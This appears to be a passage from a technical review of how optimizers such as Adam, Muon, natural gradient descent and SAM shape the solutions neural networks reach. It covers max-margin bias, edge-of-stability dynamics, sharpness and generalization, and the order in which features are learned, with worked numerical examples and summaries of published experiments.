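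Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for linear models and losses of this kind, steepest descent under any norm converges to the direction with the largest margin in that norm, provided some linear model can classify the data without error. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had already proved this for gradient descent and the L2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises later work that extended the idea to the optimizers developers use for language models. Chenyang Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that Adam converges to the largest L∞ margin, and Chen Fan and colleagues showed in 2025 that Muon converges to the largest spectral-norm margin. Both proofs simplify the optimizer, setting $\epsilon$ to zero for Adam and assuming an exact singular value decomposition at every step for Muon.

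Setting Adam's $\epsilon$ to zero changes which solution it selects. In 2021 Bohan Wang and colleagues analysed Adam without momentum but with $\epsilon$ kept, and found that it tends to the L2 max-margin solution, as gradient descent does. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and eventually $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator in Adam's update. Adam then divides every gradient entry by nearly the same number, which makes it essentially gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave $\epsilon$ out because in practice it is negligible throughout training. That seems the better guide to real runs, but their theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, where the $\epsilon$ in real Adam would no longer be negligible.

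### From linear models to networks

Gronich and Vardi extend the results for Adam and Muon to smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $\alpha$, and smooth if its output has no kinks as the weights change. A network of several layers with a squared ReLU between them (which sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones) meets both conditions. Ordinary ReLU networks are homogeneous but not smooth. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which aren't homogeneous because they add each layer's input to its output and the two parts scale differently.

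The proof also assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, infinitely small steps, and weights whose direction converges with every training example classified correctly. Under these conditions, Adam's weights tend to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest L∞ margin. Muon's weights tend to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin under a different norm, the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. This is weaker than the linear result, since a direction can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the largest margin.

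Developers usually combine the two optimizers, as DeepSeek did when it kept AdamW for the embeddings. Gronich and Vardi cover a version of this mixture with plain Adam. The norm is then

$$\lVert\theta\rVert = \max\left\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\,\lVert W\rVert_{\text{sp}},\ \lVert u\rVert_\infty\right\}$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_{\text{sp}}$ is the largest singular value among the matrices trained with Muon, $u$ holds the weights trained with Adam, and $\eta_M$ and $\eta_A$ are the two learning rates. The ratio of the learning rates is part of the norm, so a developer who raises one of them to speed up part of the network also shifts the solution that the network tends towards.

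The theory was tested on networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 2,048 images and ten random starts, until the loss fell to $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and a sign-based optimizer the largest L∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. These experiments support the claim that optimizers select different weights, but they measure margins, so they don't show how differently the trained networks classify new images.

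### Muon as people run it

In *From Spectral to Frobenius* (October 2026), Wu, Mansouri and Zhu analysed the standard implementation of Muon, which divides the gradient matrix by its overall size plus a constant of $10^{-7}$ and then applies five Newton–Schulz rounds. They proved that on linear classification, with small enough steps, it ends at the direction with the largest margin under the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of all the entries in a matrix. Gradient descent ends at the same direction. The result holds with or without momentum.

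The reason is the same as for Adam's $\epsilon$. As the loss falls towards zero, the gradient $G$ becomes much smaller than the constant $10^{-7}$, so the matrix that enters the Newton–Schulz rounds is roughly $G/10^{-7}$ and its singular values are tiny. The cubic and higher terms of each round then hardly matter, and the round just multiplies every singular value by 3.4445. Five rounds multiply them by about 485, which still leaves them well below 1 and in the same proportions. Muon's update therefore becomes an ordinary gradient step with a large learning rate.

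In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the only input is the 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent keeps the 2:1 ratio in the weights, and exact Muon gives both diagonal weights the same value. Muon with five rounds and no constant gives the weaker direction the larger weight, because it scales the singular values to 0.89 and 0.45 and the five rounds then turn them into about 0.69 and 1.11. With the constant restored, the ratio drifted towards 2 over 500,000 updates, and it did so sooner with a larger constant.

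Wu and colleagues also found ways to keep the spectral bias. One is to use a cubic polynomial for the rounds and increase their number with the logarithm of the step number. Their formula gives 35 rounds at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000, compared with five in the standard version.

The takeover by the constant probably doesn't matter for a language model. With five rounds it requires gradients well below $2\times10^{-10}$, and a language model's loss cannot approach zero because the next word is often uncertain (hence the 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula). But even when gradients are large, if a direction's singular value is one ten-thousandth of the gradient's overall size, five rounds raise it only to about 0.05, while stronger directions come out near 1. So for its weakest directions, real Muon behaves more like gradient descent than the formula $UV^\top$ suggests. Wu and colleagues studied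 only linear models that see all their data at every step, and left open whether their result carries over to large networks.

### When preconditioning helps on new data

We can know that two rules reach different solutions without knowing which one predicts better. Before 2020, several groups had reported that adaptive and second-order optimizers generalize worse than SGD, and others had found the opposite. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, answered the question for linear regression with more weights than training examples. They compared gradient descent with natural gradient descent, a second-order method whose preconditioner is the inverse of a curvature matrix called the Fisher information.

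The solution depends on where that matrix comes from. Suppose a second-order method estimates curvature only from the training input (2, 1). The estimate is proportional to $xx^\top$, and its (pseudo-)inverse still maps $x$ to a multiple of itself, so the formula for $w$ gives (2, 1) again. The method reaches the same solution as gradient descent by a different route. Amari and colleagues show that this holds for any number of training examples in linear regression. Update rules of this kind fit the view that better optimizers change only the speed of training.

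Suppose the curvature describes all the inputs the model might receive, and their first entry typically varies twice as much as their second. Then $P = \text{diag}(\tfrac14, 1)$, the final weights are (1.25, 2.5), and the prediction on (0, 1) is 2.5. This solution keeps the model's typical output on those inputs small, rather than keeping the weights small as gradient descent does. Estimating this curvature requires unlabelled data beyond the training set, or assumptions about the curvature's structure such as those behind K-FAC.

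Which solution is better depends on the task:

- If the training answers contain random errors, natural gradient descent with the wider curvature matrix does best at the end of training, because it carries less of that noise over to new inputs. No other preconditioner in the class they studied does better on this count.
- If the answers are clean and the true rule depends about equally on every direction of the input, gradient descent does better.
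- If the true rule depends mainly on directions in which the inputs hardly vary, natural gradient descent does better again.

The best preconditioner depends on the true rule, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Amari and colleagues also found that stopping early can favour gradient descent even where natural gradient descent would eventually do better.

They checked these predictions on small two-layer networks trained to imitate other networks on images. With 1,024 training examples and noisy answers, gradient descent's error rose faster than the second-order method's as the noise grew. When they estimated the curvature from fewer unlabelled images, the second-order method's results moved closer to gradient descent's. The theory predates Muon, and it doesn't cover Adam because Adam's preconditioner changes during training. But it undermines the general claim that faster optimizers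 find worse solutions.

### How much the architecture decides

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce their input, using only one training image, a handwritten 7. A network can reach zero training loss on this task either by copying whatever image it receives or by drawing a 7 every time.

Architecture strongly affected what the networks learned. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, learned something close to copying when they had up to about five layers. With 20 layers they drew the 7 whatever the input was, and at intermediate depths they behaved like edge detectors. A network with one fully connected layer reproduced the part of a new image that resembled the 7 and turned the rest into random noise. This happened because gradient descent never changes the weights in directions orthogonal to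 the training image, so they keep their random starting values in those directions.

The choice of optimizer also mattered. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with SGD at three learning rates and with Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and Adamax, and reported "drastically different inductive biases on test examples". They compared the optimizers by looking at output images and used different learning rates for different optimizers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the update rule. How they drew the random starting weights also mattered.

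Training on one image is an extreme case, and more data greatly narrowed the range of solutions that training could find. When trained on all 60,000 digits, even the deepest convolutional network learned to copy its input. Fully connected networks copied digits but failed to copy other patterns.

Some researchers think that the architecture generally matters more than the optimizer in determining which solution training finds. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the probability that SGD or a variant of it ends at a particular function, meaning a particular set of answers on test images, with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. They estimated the second probability with a statistical approximation for wide networks. The two agreed closely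 across several architectures and datasets. They concluded that most of the preference for functions that generalize well comes from how the architecture maps weights to functions, and that the choice of optimizer makes a second-order difference.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients. One of their methods draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is feasible only with a few training examples, but in that setting the resulting networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD.

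This argument depends on almost all the random weights that fit the data giving the same answer, which would leave the optimizer little influence. The linear model in the worked example, with only two weights, does not meet that condition. If we draw $w_1$ and $w_2$ from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, their predictions on (0, 1) average exactly 1, the gradient descent answer, but have a standard deviation of about 0.9. The answers from sign steps (1.67) and coordinate descent (0) are both typical of that distribution, so the update rule determines which answer training finds. Researchers disagree about how often large networks meet the condition, and on which inputs.

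Peleg and Hein (2024) replied with a similar comparison between random and SGD-trained networks, again with few training examples. Making networks wider improved SGD's results but not those of random networks, so they attributed that benefit to SGD. Making networks deeper hurt both, which they attributed to the architecture.

Test accuracy may also be too coarse a measure. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a digit task in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Every optimizer started from the same weights, and training on each task ended when test error stopped improving. Networks trained with Shampoo kept more of their accuracy on the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions. Accuracy on the latest task alone would not have shown these differences. The most direct test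 relies on random guessing, which cannot fit the training data of a large network, so nobody can repeat it at the scale where optimizers like Muon are used.

### Different or more extreme

All three solutions in the worked example have the same training loss, and each is the smallest solution by the norm that its update rule follows. The solution (2.5, 0) may look the most extreme because it ignores half of the input, but it would be exactly right if that half were irrelevant.

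Something similar holds for classifiers. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the linear classifier steepest descent finds is also the one most robust to input changes measured in a particular norm. For the earlier training input (2, 1), the changes to the two entries must total at least 3 before the sign solution misclassifies the input, compared with 2.5 for the gradient solution and 2 for coordinate descent. If both entries may change by the same amount at once, the order reverses, and the change needed in each entry is 2 for coordinate descent, 1.67 for the gradient solution and 1.5 for the sign solution. Because the most robust solution depends on the kind of change, Adam's bias may be a poor choice for a given use, but it is hard to see it as a step towards exploiting the objective.

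Errors in the training answers are the closest thing in this theory to a flawed objective, because a model that fits them perfectly has learned something false. Amari and colleagues find that the more sophisticated method best limits the harm from these errors if training runs to the end. They also prove that the harm grows steadily with training time under every fixed preconditioner they consider. A rule that gets further in the same number of steps could therefore fit more of the errors, but so could plain gradient descent run for more steps.

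## Whether better optimizers settle where the loss is more sharply curved

Two networks can have the same loss, but a small change in their weights can raise it much more in one than in the other. Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, measures this sensitivity. It affects which solution training finds because an optimizer cannot stay at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

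### The stability limit

Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_t = (1-\eta h)\,w_t$$

The weight shrinks towards zero only if $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which means $h$ must be below $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 200. At $h = 150$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it overshoots zero but still approaches it. At $h = 1000$, each step multiplies the weight by −9, and a weight that starts at 0.001 passes 500 after six steps.

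An adaptive optimizer might divide this weight's step by 10. Then $\eta h/10 = 1$, the multiplier is 0, and the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Newton's method divides the step by $h$, so the multiplier is $1-\eta$ for any $h$, and the curvature doesn't limit the learning rate.

With many weights, the same condition applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether training is stable. Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of the previous running total that each step keeps. For $\beta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 380.

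The limit can rule out solutions. Suppose a model with weights $a$ and $b$ predicts $abx$ from input $x$, and its only training example has input 1 and answer 1. The loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ is zero wherever $ab = 1$, and its sharpness there is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and just over 400 at $(20, 0.05)$. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 can settle at the first point but not the second. With a learning rate of 0.004, it can settle at either.

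### Training at the edge

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while they trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. One was a small fully connected network trained to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening, and nobody has fully explained it.

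At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. On a true quadratic the weights would have diverged, but here training continued with the sharpness at or just above the limit. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

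The limit does hold the sharpness down. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training made the sharpness start rising at once, and it stopped only at the new limit. For a larger image network trained with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. But training with steps small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit throughout is slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps, versus 1,000 at a higher learning rate.

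Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the weights don't diverge. Suppose they swing a distance $x$ to either side of a central point $\bar w$ along the steepest direction $u$. If $S$ is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x S u + \tfrac12 x^2\, \nabla S(\bar w)$$

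The middle term changes sign with each swing, so it averages out. The last term depends on $x^2$ and keeps the same sign, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and wider swings move them further. Once the sharpness falls below the limit, the swings die down, progressive sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

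$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the swings. It is zero below the edge, and at the edge it has the value that exactly cancels progressive sharpening. The argument is informal, but the path it gives stayed close to the real weights in a range of networks, while the usual approximation, which lacks the second term, drifted away.

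The learning rate therefore sets the speed along the path and keeps training out of regions where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Raising it only to finish sooner also changes where training can end up, contrary to the view that the learning rate affects only speed.

### How adaptive optimizers get past the edge

Adam also has a limit, but it applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's preconditioner has rescaled it. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that in full-batch training this eigenvalue rose to about $38/\eta$ and stayed there, as the theory predicts for Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9. The sharpness of the loss itself usually kept rising.

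At small learning rates, the cycle is visible step by step. When training crosses the stability limit, the weights start to swing and the gradients grow. Adam's running average of squared gradients grows with them, which shortens the steps for the weights involved. Training becomes stable again even though the loss is as sharply curved as before, so the weights can move into regions of still higher curvature. In a separate run with Adam's preconditioner frozen, the sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge. At larger learning rates, the weights escaped to a flatter region instead, as they do under gradient descent.

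Cohen and colleagues found that when Adam and gradient descent with momentum took about the same number of steps to reach a solution, Adam's was generally much sharper. They don't claim that Adam always finds sharper solutions, because momentum with a small learning rate finds sharper ones than Adam with a large learning rate. Adam also ended at sharper points when its average of squared gradients gave less weight to older values.

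The central-flow analysis finds that the swings also push the weights towards lower curvature in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the equations, the path ran through sharper regions, the steps were smaller and the loss fell more slowly. So the push towards flatter regions is part of what makes RMSProp fast. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which compares Adam with gradient descent, while this analysis compares RMSProp with and without the push. An adaptive optimizer is still pushed away from sharp regions, but it can also respond to them by shortening its steps.

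The same analysis connects RMSProp to Newton's method. Once training reaches the edge of stability, RMSProp's step sizes settle near the solution of an optimization problem. At large learning rates, the problem reduces to finding the diagonal preconditioner $P$ with the smallest trace that keeps training stable, which gives the longest steps in a certain average sense. If $P$ could be any matrix and the loss curved upwards in every direction, the solution would be $P = \tfrac12 H$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and the update would point the same way as Newton's. RMSProp gets this curvature information from its own oscillations, without computing the Hessian.

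This suggests that the barrier weakens as the preconditioner gets closer to the Hessian. In the one-weight example, an exact Newton step removes it entirely. But practical second-order optimizers only approximate the Hessian, and a method that can settle in a sharp region won't necessarily do so.

### Muon

This account fits Muon less well. Without momentum, exact Muon moves a single weight by $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of the gradient, so the size of the update doesn't depend on the curvature. With $\eta = 0.01$, a weight at 0.003 goes to −0.007, then back to 0.003, and keeps alternating without settling or diverging, whether $h$ is 2 or 1,000. The loss at each point is proportional to $h$, so the bouncing does more harm when the curvature is high, and lowering the learning rate is the way to stop the bouncing.

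Whether Muon trains at an edge therefore depends on which curvature one measures. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) use the largest curvature over all steps of size 1 in the optimizer's own norm. For the L2 norm, this is ordinary sharpness. In their experiments, this curvature rose and then hovered around or above $2/\eta$ for several other norms too, including the spectral norm that underlies Muon.

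*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) instead treats Muon as gradient descent with a preconditioner, the approach that had worked for Adam. On a small network and a few thousand images, the preconditioned sharpness went well past the limit, yet the loss didn't diverge. The one-weight example behaves similarly, since its preconditioned curvature, $h/|hw| = 1/|w|$, alternates between 333 and 143, averaging more than the limit of 200. Čović and colleagues suspect a different cause in real networks, that Muon's updates line up poorly with the steepest directions, but they did not test it. They also saw the ordinary sharpness drop rapidly under Muon once the loss had converged, while under Adam and RMSProp it levelled off.

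Theory gives some reason to expect such exceptions. On a quadratic, ordinary gradient descent has a sharp learning-rate threshold, above which it diverges from almost every starting point. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) proves that only norms that come from an inner product, such as L2, have such a threshold on every quadratic. In one of the paper's two-weight examples, the first threshold is a learning rate of 1.33, but about a third of starting directions still converge at rates up to 2. The proof assumes a smooth norm, and the spectral norm is not smooth.

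The largest of these tests, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum. Sharpness in Muon's own norm again levelled off, but two other signs of the edge of stability did not always occur together. For gradient descent on one weight, at $h = 2/\eta$ the loss stops changing and each update exactly reverses the last. Under Muon, the loss could nearly stop changing while successive updates were far from opposite. Raising the learning rate partway through training sometimes increased the loss at first but led to a lower validation loss at the end.

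Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, trained a language model of 124 million weights and compared Muon and Adam at the same validation loss. The two optimizers' updates were about the same size and had about the same predicted drop in loss to first order. But the curvature along Adam's update was on average 1.76 times the curvature along Muon's, so curvature cancelled more of the predicted drop for Adam. This helps to explain why Muon trains faster, but it doesn't show that Muon's networks are flatter, because the most sharply curved direction may be one that Muon's updates mostly avoid.

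### Whether sharper solutions are worse

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions should generalize better. One way to see why is to treat the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If its lowest point lies 0.1 away along the most sharply curved direction, where the curvature is $h$, the trained network's loss on new data is $\tfrac12 h \times 0.1^2$ above the minimum. That is 0.01 for $h = 2$ and 1 for $h = 200$. The argument also fits a common observation, recounted by Pascanu and colleagues, that networks trained on small random batches generalize better than networks trained on all the data at once. On this account, the noise from the batches keeps training out of narrow low points.

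In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the serious objection that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function. For example, the model that predicts $abx$ has a sharpness of 2 at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and over 400 at $(20, 0.05)$. It predicts $x$ for every input at both points, so the sharper solution can't generalize any worse. The objection matters most when comparing optimizers, since they tend to leave weights at different scales.

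Adaptive sharpness is meant to fix this by measuring how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Raising both $a$ and $b$ by 1 per cent raises their product by about 2 per cent anywhere on the curve $ab = 1$, so the two points are equally sharp by this measure.

Čović and colleagues used it on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, after tuning each optimizer separately. They trained once with a fixed learning rate and once with the more usual decaying rate.

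| Optimizer | Adaptive sharpness, fixed rate | Adaptive sharpness, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |

In this experiment, Muon, the better optimizer, found the flattest solutions with a fixed learning rate and the sharpest with a decaying one.

The link between sharpness and generalization was also conditional. With a fixed learning rate, sharper runs of the same optimizer tended to have a larger gap between training and validation accuracy, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69. This pattern disappeared with a decaying rate, which gave better accuracy for every optimizer. The pattern also did not hold across optimizers, since Muon had low sharpness at a fixed rate without a correspondingly small gap. Čović and colleagues conclude that adaptive sharpness removes much, but not all, of the scaling problem. The experiment is small,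 but it gives little support for ranking optimizers by the sharpness of their solutions.

Other researchers have built the preference for flatness into the update rule. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the loss with the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

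At the minimum of the one-weight loss this worst value is $\tfrac12 h\rho^2$, so when two solutions have equal loss, SAM's objective is lower at the flatter one. In practice each update moves a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step. Pascanu and colleagues cite SAM in support of their thesis because it is meant to improve generalization, not speed up convergence, and they note that it has done better than adding a flatness penalty to the loss. Plain SAM measures distance in raw weights, so it also has the rescaling problem, which an adaptive version from 2021 is meant to fix. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) combines the idea behind SAM with Muon.

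These experiments cannot show whether sharper networks exploit a flawed reward more, because none of them uses a proxy reward that differs from what people want. They train networks to label images or predict text and judge them by their loss or accuracy. Researchers have proposed sharpness-based remedies for reward hacking, but the link between sharpness and reward hacking needs its own evidence. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to a change in the weights, while whether an optimum is extreme depends on what the network does. In the earlier example of the ten working hours, the score is a straight line with no curvature, and maximizing it still reduces the true value to zero.

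## The order in which features are learned

A network usually learns some patterns in its training data long before others. The order matters when several patterns predict the same answer, because a network that already uses one of them gains little from learning the rest. Plain gradient descent tends to learn the strongest or simplest pattern first, which researchers call simplicity bias. Adam and Muon weaken this bias, and in some experiments this changes what the trained network does on new inputs.

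### Two patterns in a linear network

The clearest account comes from networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how such networks learn under gradient descent, and found long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops, much as in ordinary networks.

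The network multiplies its input by a matrix $U$ and then by a matrix $V$, so overall it multiplies by $W = VU$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and answers. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits it into patterns, each of which links one direction in the inputs to one direction in the answers and has a strength given by its singular value $s$. In data that link the features of animals to their names, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries. Training is complete when $W$ contains every pattern at its full strength.

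If the starting weights are tiny and line up with the patterns, each pattern develops independently of the others. Suppose the first layer multiplies a pattern by $u$ and the second by $v$. The network has then learned the strength $q = uv$, and the pattern contributes $\tfrac12(uv - s)^2$ to the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is $v(uv - s)$, so each layer's weight grows at a rate proportional to the other layer's weight. With $u = v$ this gives

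$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q\,(s - q)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Growth is very slow while $q$ is near zero, then fast, then slow again as $q$ approaches $s$. The time it takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

Dragutinović and colleagues compare this with spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon that has no momentum and uses an exact singular value decomposition. It takes an equal step in every direction, so $u$ and $v$ grow at the same constant speed for every pattern, whatever its strength. The learned strength is $q = t^2$ until it reaches $s$ at time $\sqrt{s}$, when the pattern is complete. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*.

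Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, and let gradient descent start from $q = 0.001$ for both.

| Rule | Strong pattern ($s = 4$) learned | Weak pattern ($s = 1$) learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (to 99%) | 1.61 | 5.75 |
| Spectral gradient descent | 2 | 1 |

Times can be compared only within a row, because a learning rate means something different under each rule. Gradient descent takes 3.6 times as long to learn the weak pattern as the strong one, and this ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. When the strong pattern is 99% complete, the weak one has reached only about 2% of its full strength. Under the spectral rule, the weak pattern finishes first, in half the time the strong one takes. Both patterns have strength 1 at that point, so the strong one is a quarter complete.

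### Why avoiding saddle points is faster

At $u = v = 0$ the slope is zero, but the loss is not at its lowest. Raising $u$ and $v$ together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so this is a saddle point. Gradient descent slows down near it because the steps are proportional to the slope.

In the example, training starts near a saddle point with a loss of 8.5. Gradient descent eventually leaves it and fits the strong pattern, then arrives near another saddle point, where only the weak pattern remains to be fitted. The loss stays at about 0.5 until gradient descent starts to fit that pattern too. The spectral rule discards the size of the gradient, so small slopes don't slow it down, and its loss falls steadily to zero.

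Gradient descent is slower, but between the two saddle points it produces a good solution that contains only the strong pattern. The spectral rule never produces this simpler network, because it makes both patterns grow from the start.

With more layers, the spectral rule takes more similar times to learn strong and weak patterns. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues show that with $L$ layers it finishes learning each pattern at a time proportional to $s^{1/L}$, so with four layers the strong pattern in the example takes only 1.4 times as long as the weak one.

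Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a simplified form of attention. Under gradient descent the attention heads become active one at a time, while under the spectral rule they all grow together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed two, gradient descent activated only two heads and the spectral rule activated all 20.

### From a different order to a different solution

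None of this changes the final product $W$ in the linear network, because both rules end with both patterns at full strength. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) shows that both rules also split the product between the two layers in the same balanced way if the starting weights are close to zero. On a task like this, Muon reaches the same network sooner, and the difference matters only if training stops early.

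Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues study data in which some classes are much rarer than others, and the rare classes correspond to the weak patterns. They prove that for a linear model the spectral rule has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient descent until it has fitted that class, and that the gap grows over that period. Both methods eventually reach the same loss, so the choice between them matters when training stops early.

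The order changes the final solution when the patterns are redundant. Suppose a model predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are each the product of two weights and both start at 0.001. Its only training example has the input (2, 1) and the correct answer 2. The model could get this answer using either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone.

Under gradient descent, $a$ grows much faster than $b$, because $x_1$ is twice as large as $x_2$ and growth compounds. By the time $b$ has grown 31-fold, $a$ has grown almost 1,000-fold and the loss is zero. At that point $a \approx 0.98$ and $b \approx 0.03$, so the stronger input contributes 98% of the answer. The spectral rule moves all four weights at the same speed, so it stops at $a = b = 0.67$, where the weaker input contributes a third of the answer. Training stops changing either model once its loss is zero, so the two solutions stay different.

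Which model does better on new data depends on which input still predicts the answer there. If $x_2$ was linked to the answer only by accident and the link breaks, the gradient descent model loses little accuracy, but it fails almost completely if the same happens to $x_1$. Researchers call an input with such an accidental link a spurious feature. The standard example is an image classifier that identifies birds by their background.

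### A pixel that reveals the answer

Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to every training image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so that a network could identify the digit from either the handwriting or the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network for ten passes over the data, in batches of 64 images, and chose the best learning rate for each optimizer. They then tested the trained networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

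The SGD network relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than the Muon network. At the end of training, when the pixel and the handwriting disagreed, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD's preference showed no sign of reversing in a run ten times as long. Both networks had learned both features, since a simple classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer, but they weighted them differently.

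Dragutinović and colleagues then changed only the brightness of the pixel. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon when the training pixel had been faint, and less accurate when it had been bright. Following the linear theory, they argue that SGD learns a faint pixel late because it is a weaker pattern than the handwriting. SGD fits a bright pixel first because it is the stronger pattern, which leaves less training error for the handwriting to reduce, while Muon learns the two together. The ranking also reversed when only 90 or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

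This is the most informative of their experiments because only the brightness changes. But they compared the optimizers by taking each one at the point in training when it did best on the images without the pixel. A developer could pick that point only by knowing which feature was spurious.

### Shared structure

Their two other experiments use tasks that a network can either memorize case by case or solve with one rule. One is the routing task described earlier, in which training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of channels and only SGD gave the right answers on the unseen pairings. Every pairing uses the same mapping and passes through one shared layer. SGD reduced that layer to about four directions, which is all the mapping requires, while spectral gradient descent used many more.

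Under gradient descent, a rule that works for every pairing grows exponentially faster than separate rules for each pairing, because the gradients from all the pairings add up. The spectral update rule removes this advantage by taking the same size step in every direction, so the random starting weights have more influence on which solution training finds.

In the other experiment, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer learned to continue sequences of eight numbers arranged in a circle. Each sequence moved around the circle by a fixed skip. Dragutinović and colleagues trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on a skip of −2. The SGD network predicted the new sequences almost as well as those with a skip of 2. The Muon network fitted the training skips but did poorly on the new one. The SGD network relied on one head more than the other, while the Muon network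 used both about equally.

The result held when Dragutinović and colleagues changed the held-out skip or used three or four heads per layer, but not under several changes that would make the model more like a real language model. When they replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, neither optimizer found the shared rule. The same happened when they added layer normalization or the fully connected layers that real transformers have between attention layers. SGD also did worse with smaller heads. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a general rule, but SGD's advantage is fragile.

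### Adam and richer features

The same mechanism can favour the more advanced optimizer. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with SGD and found that networks trained with Adam used more of the available features and performed better when some features were spurious.

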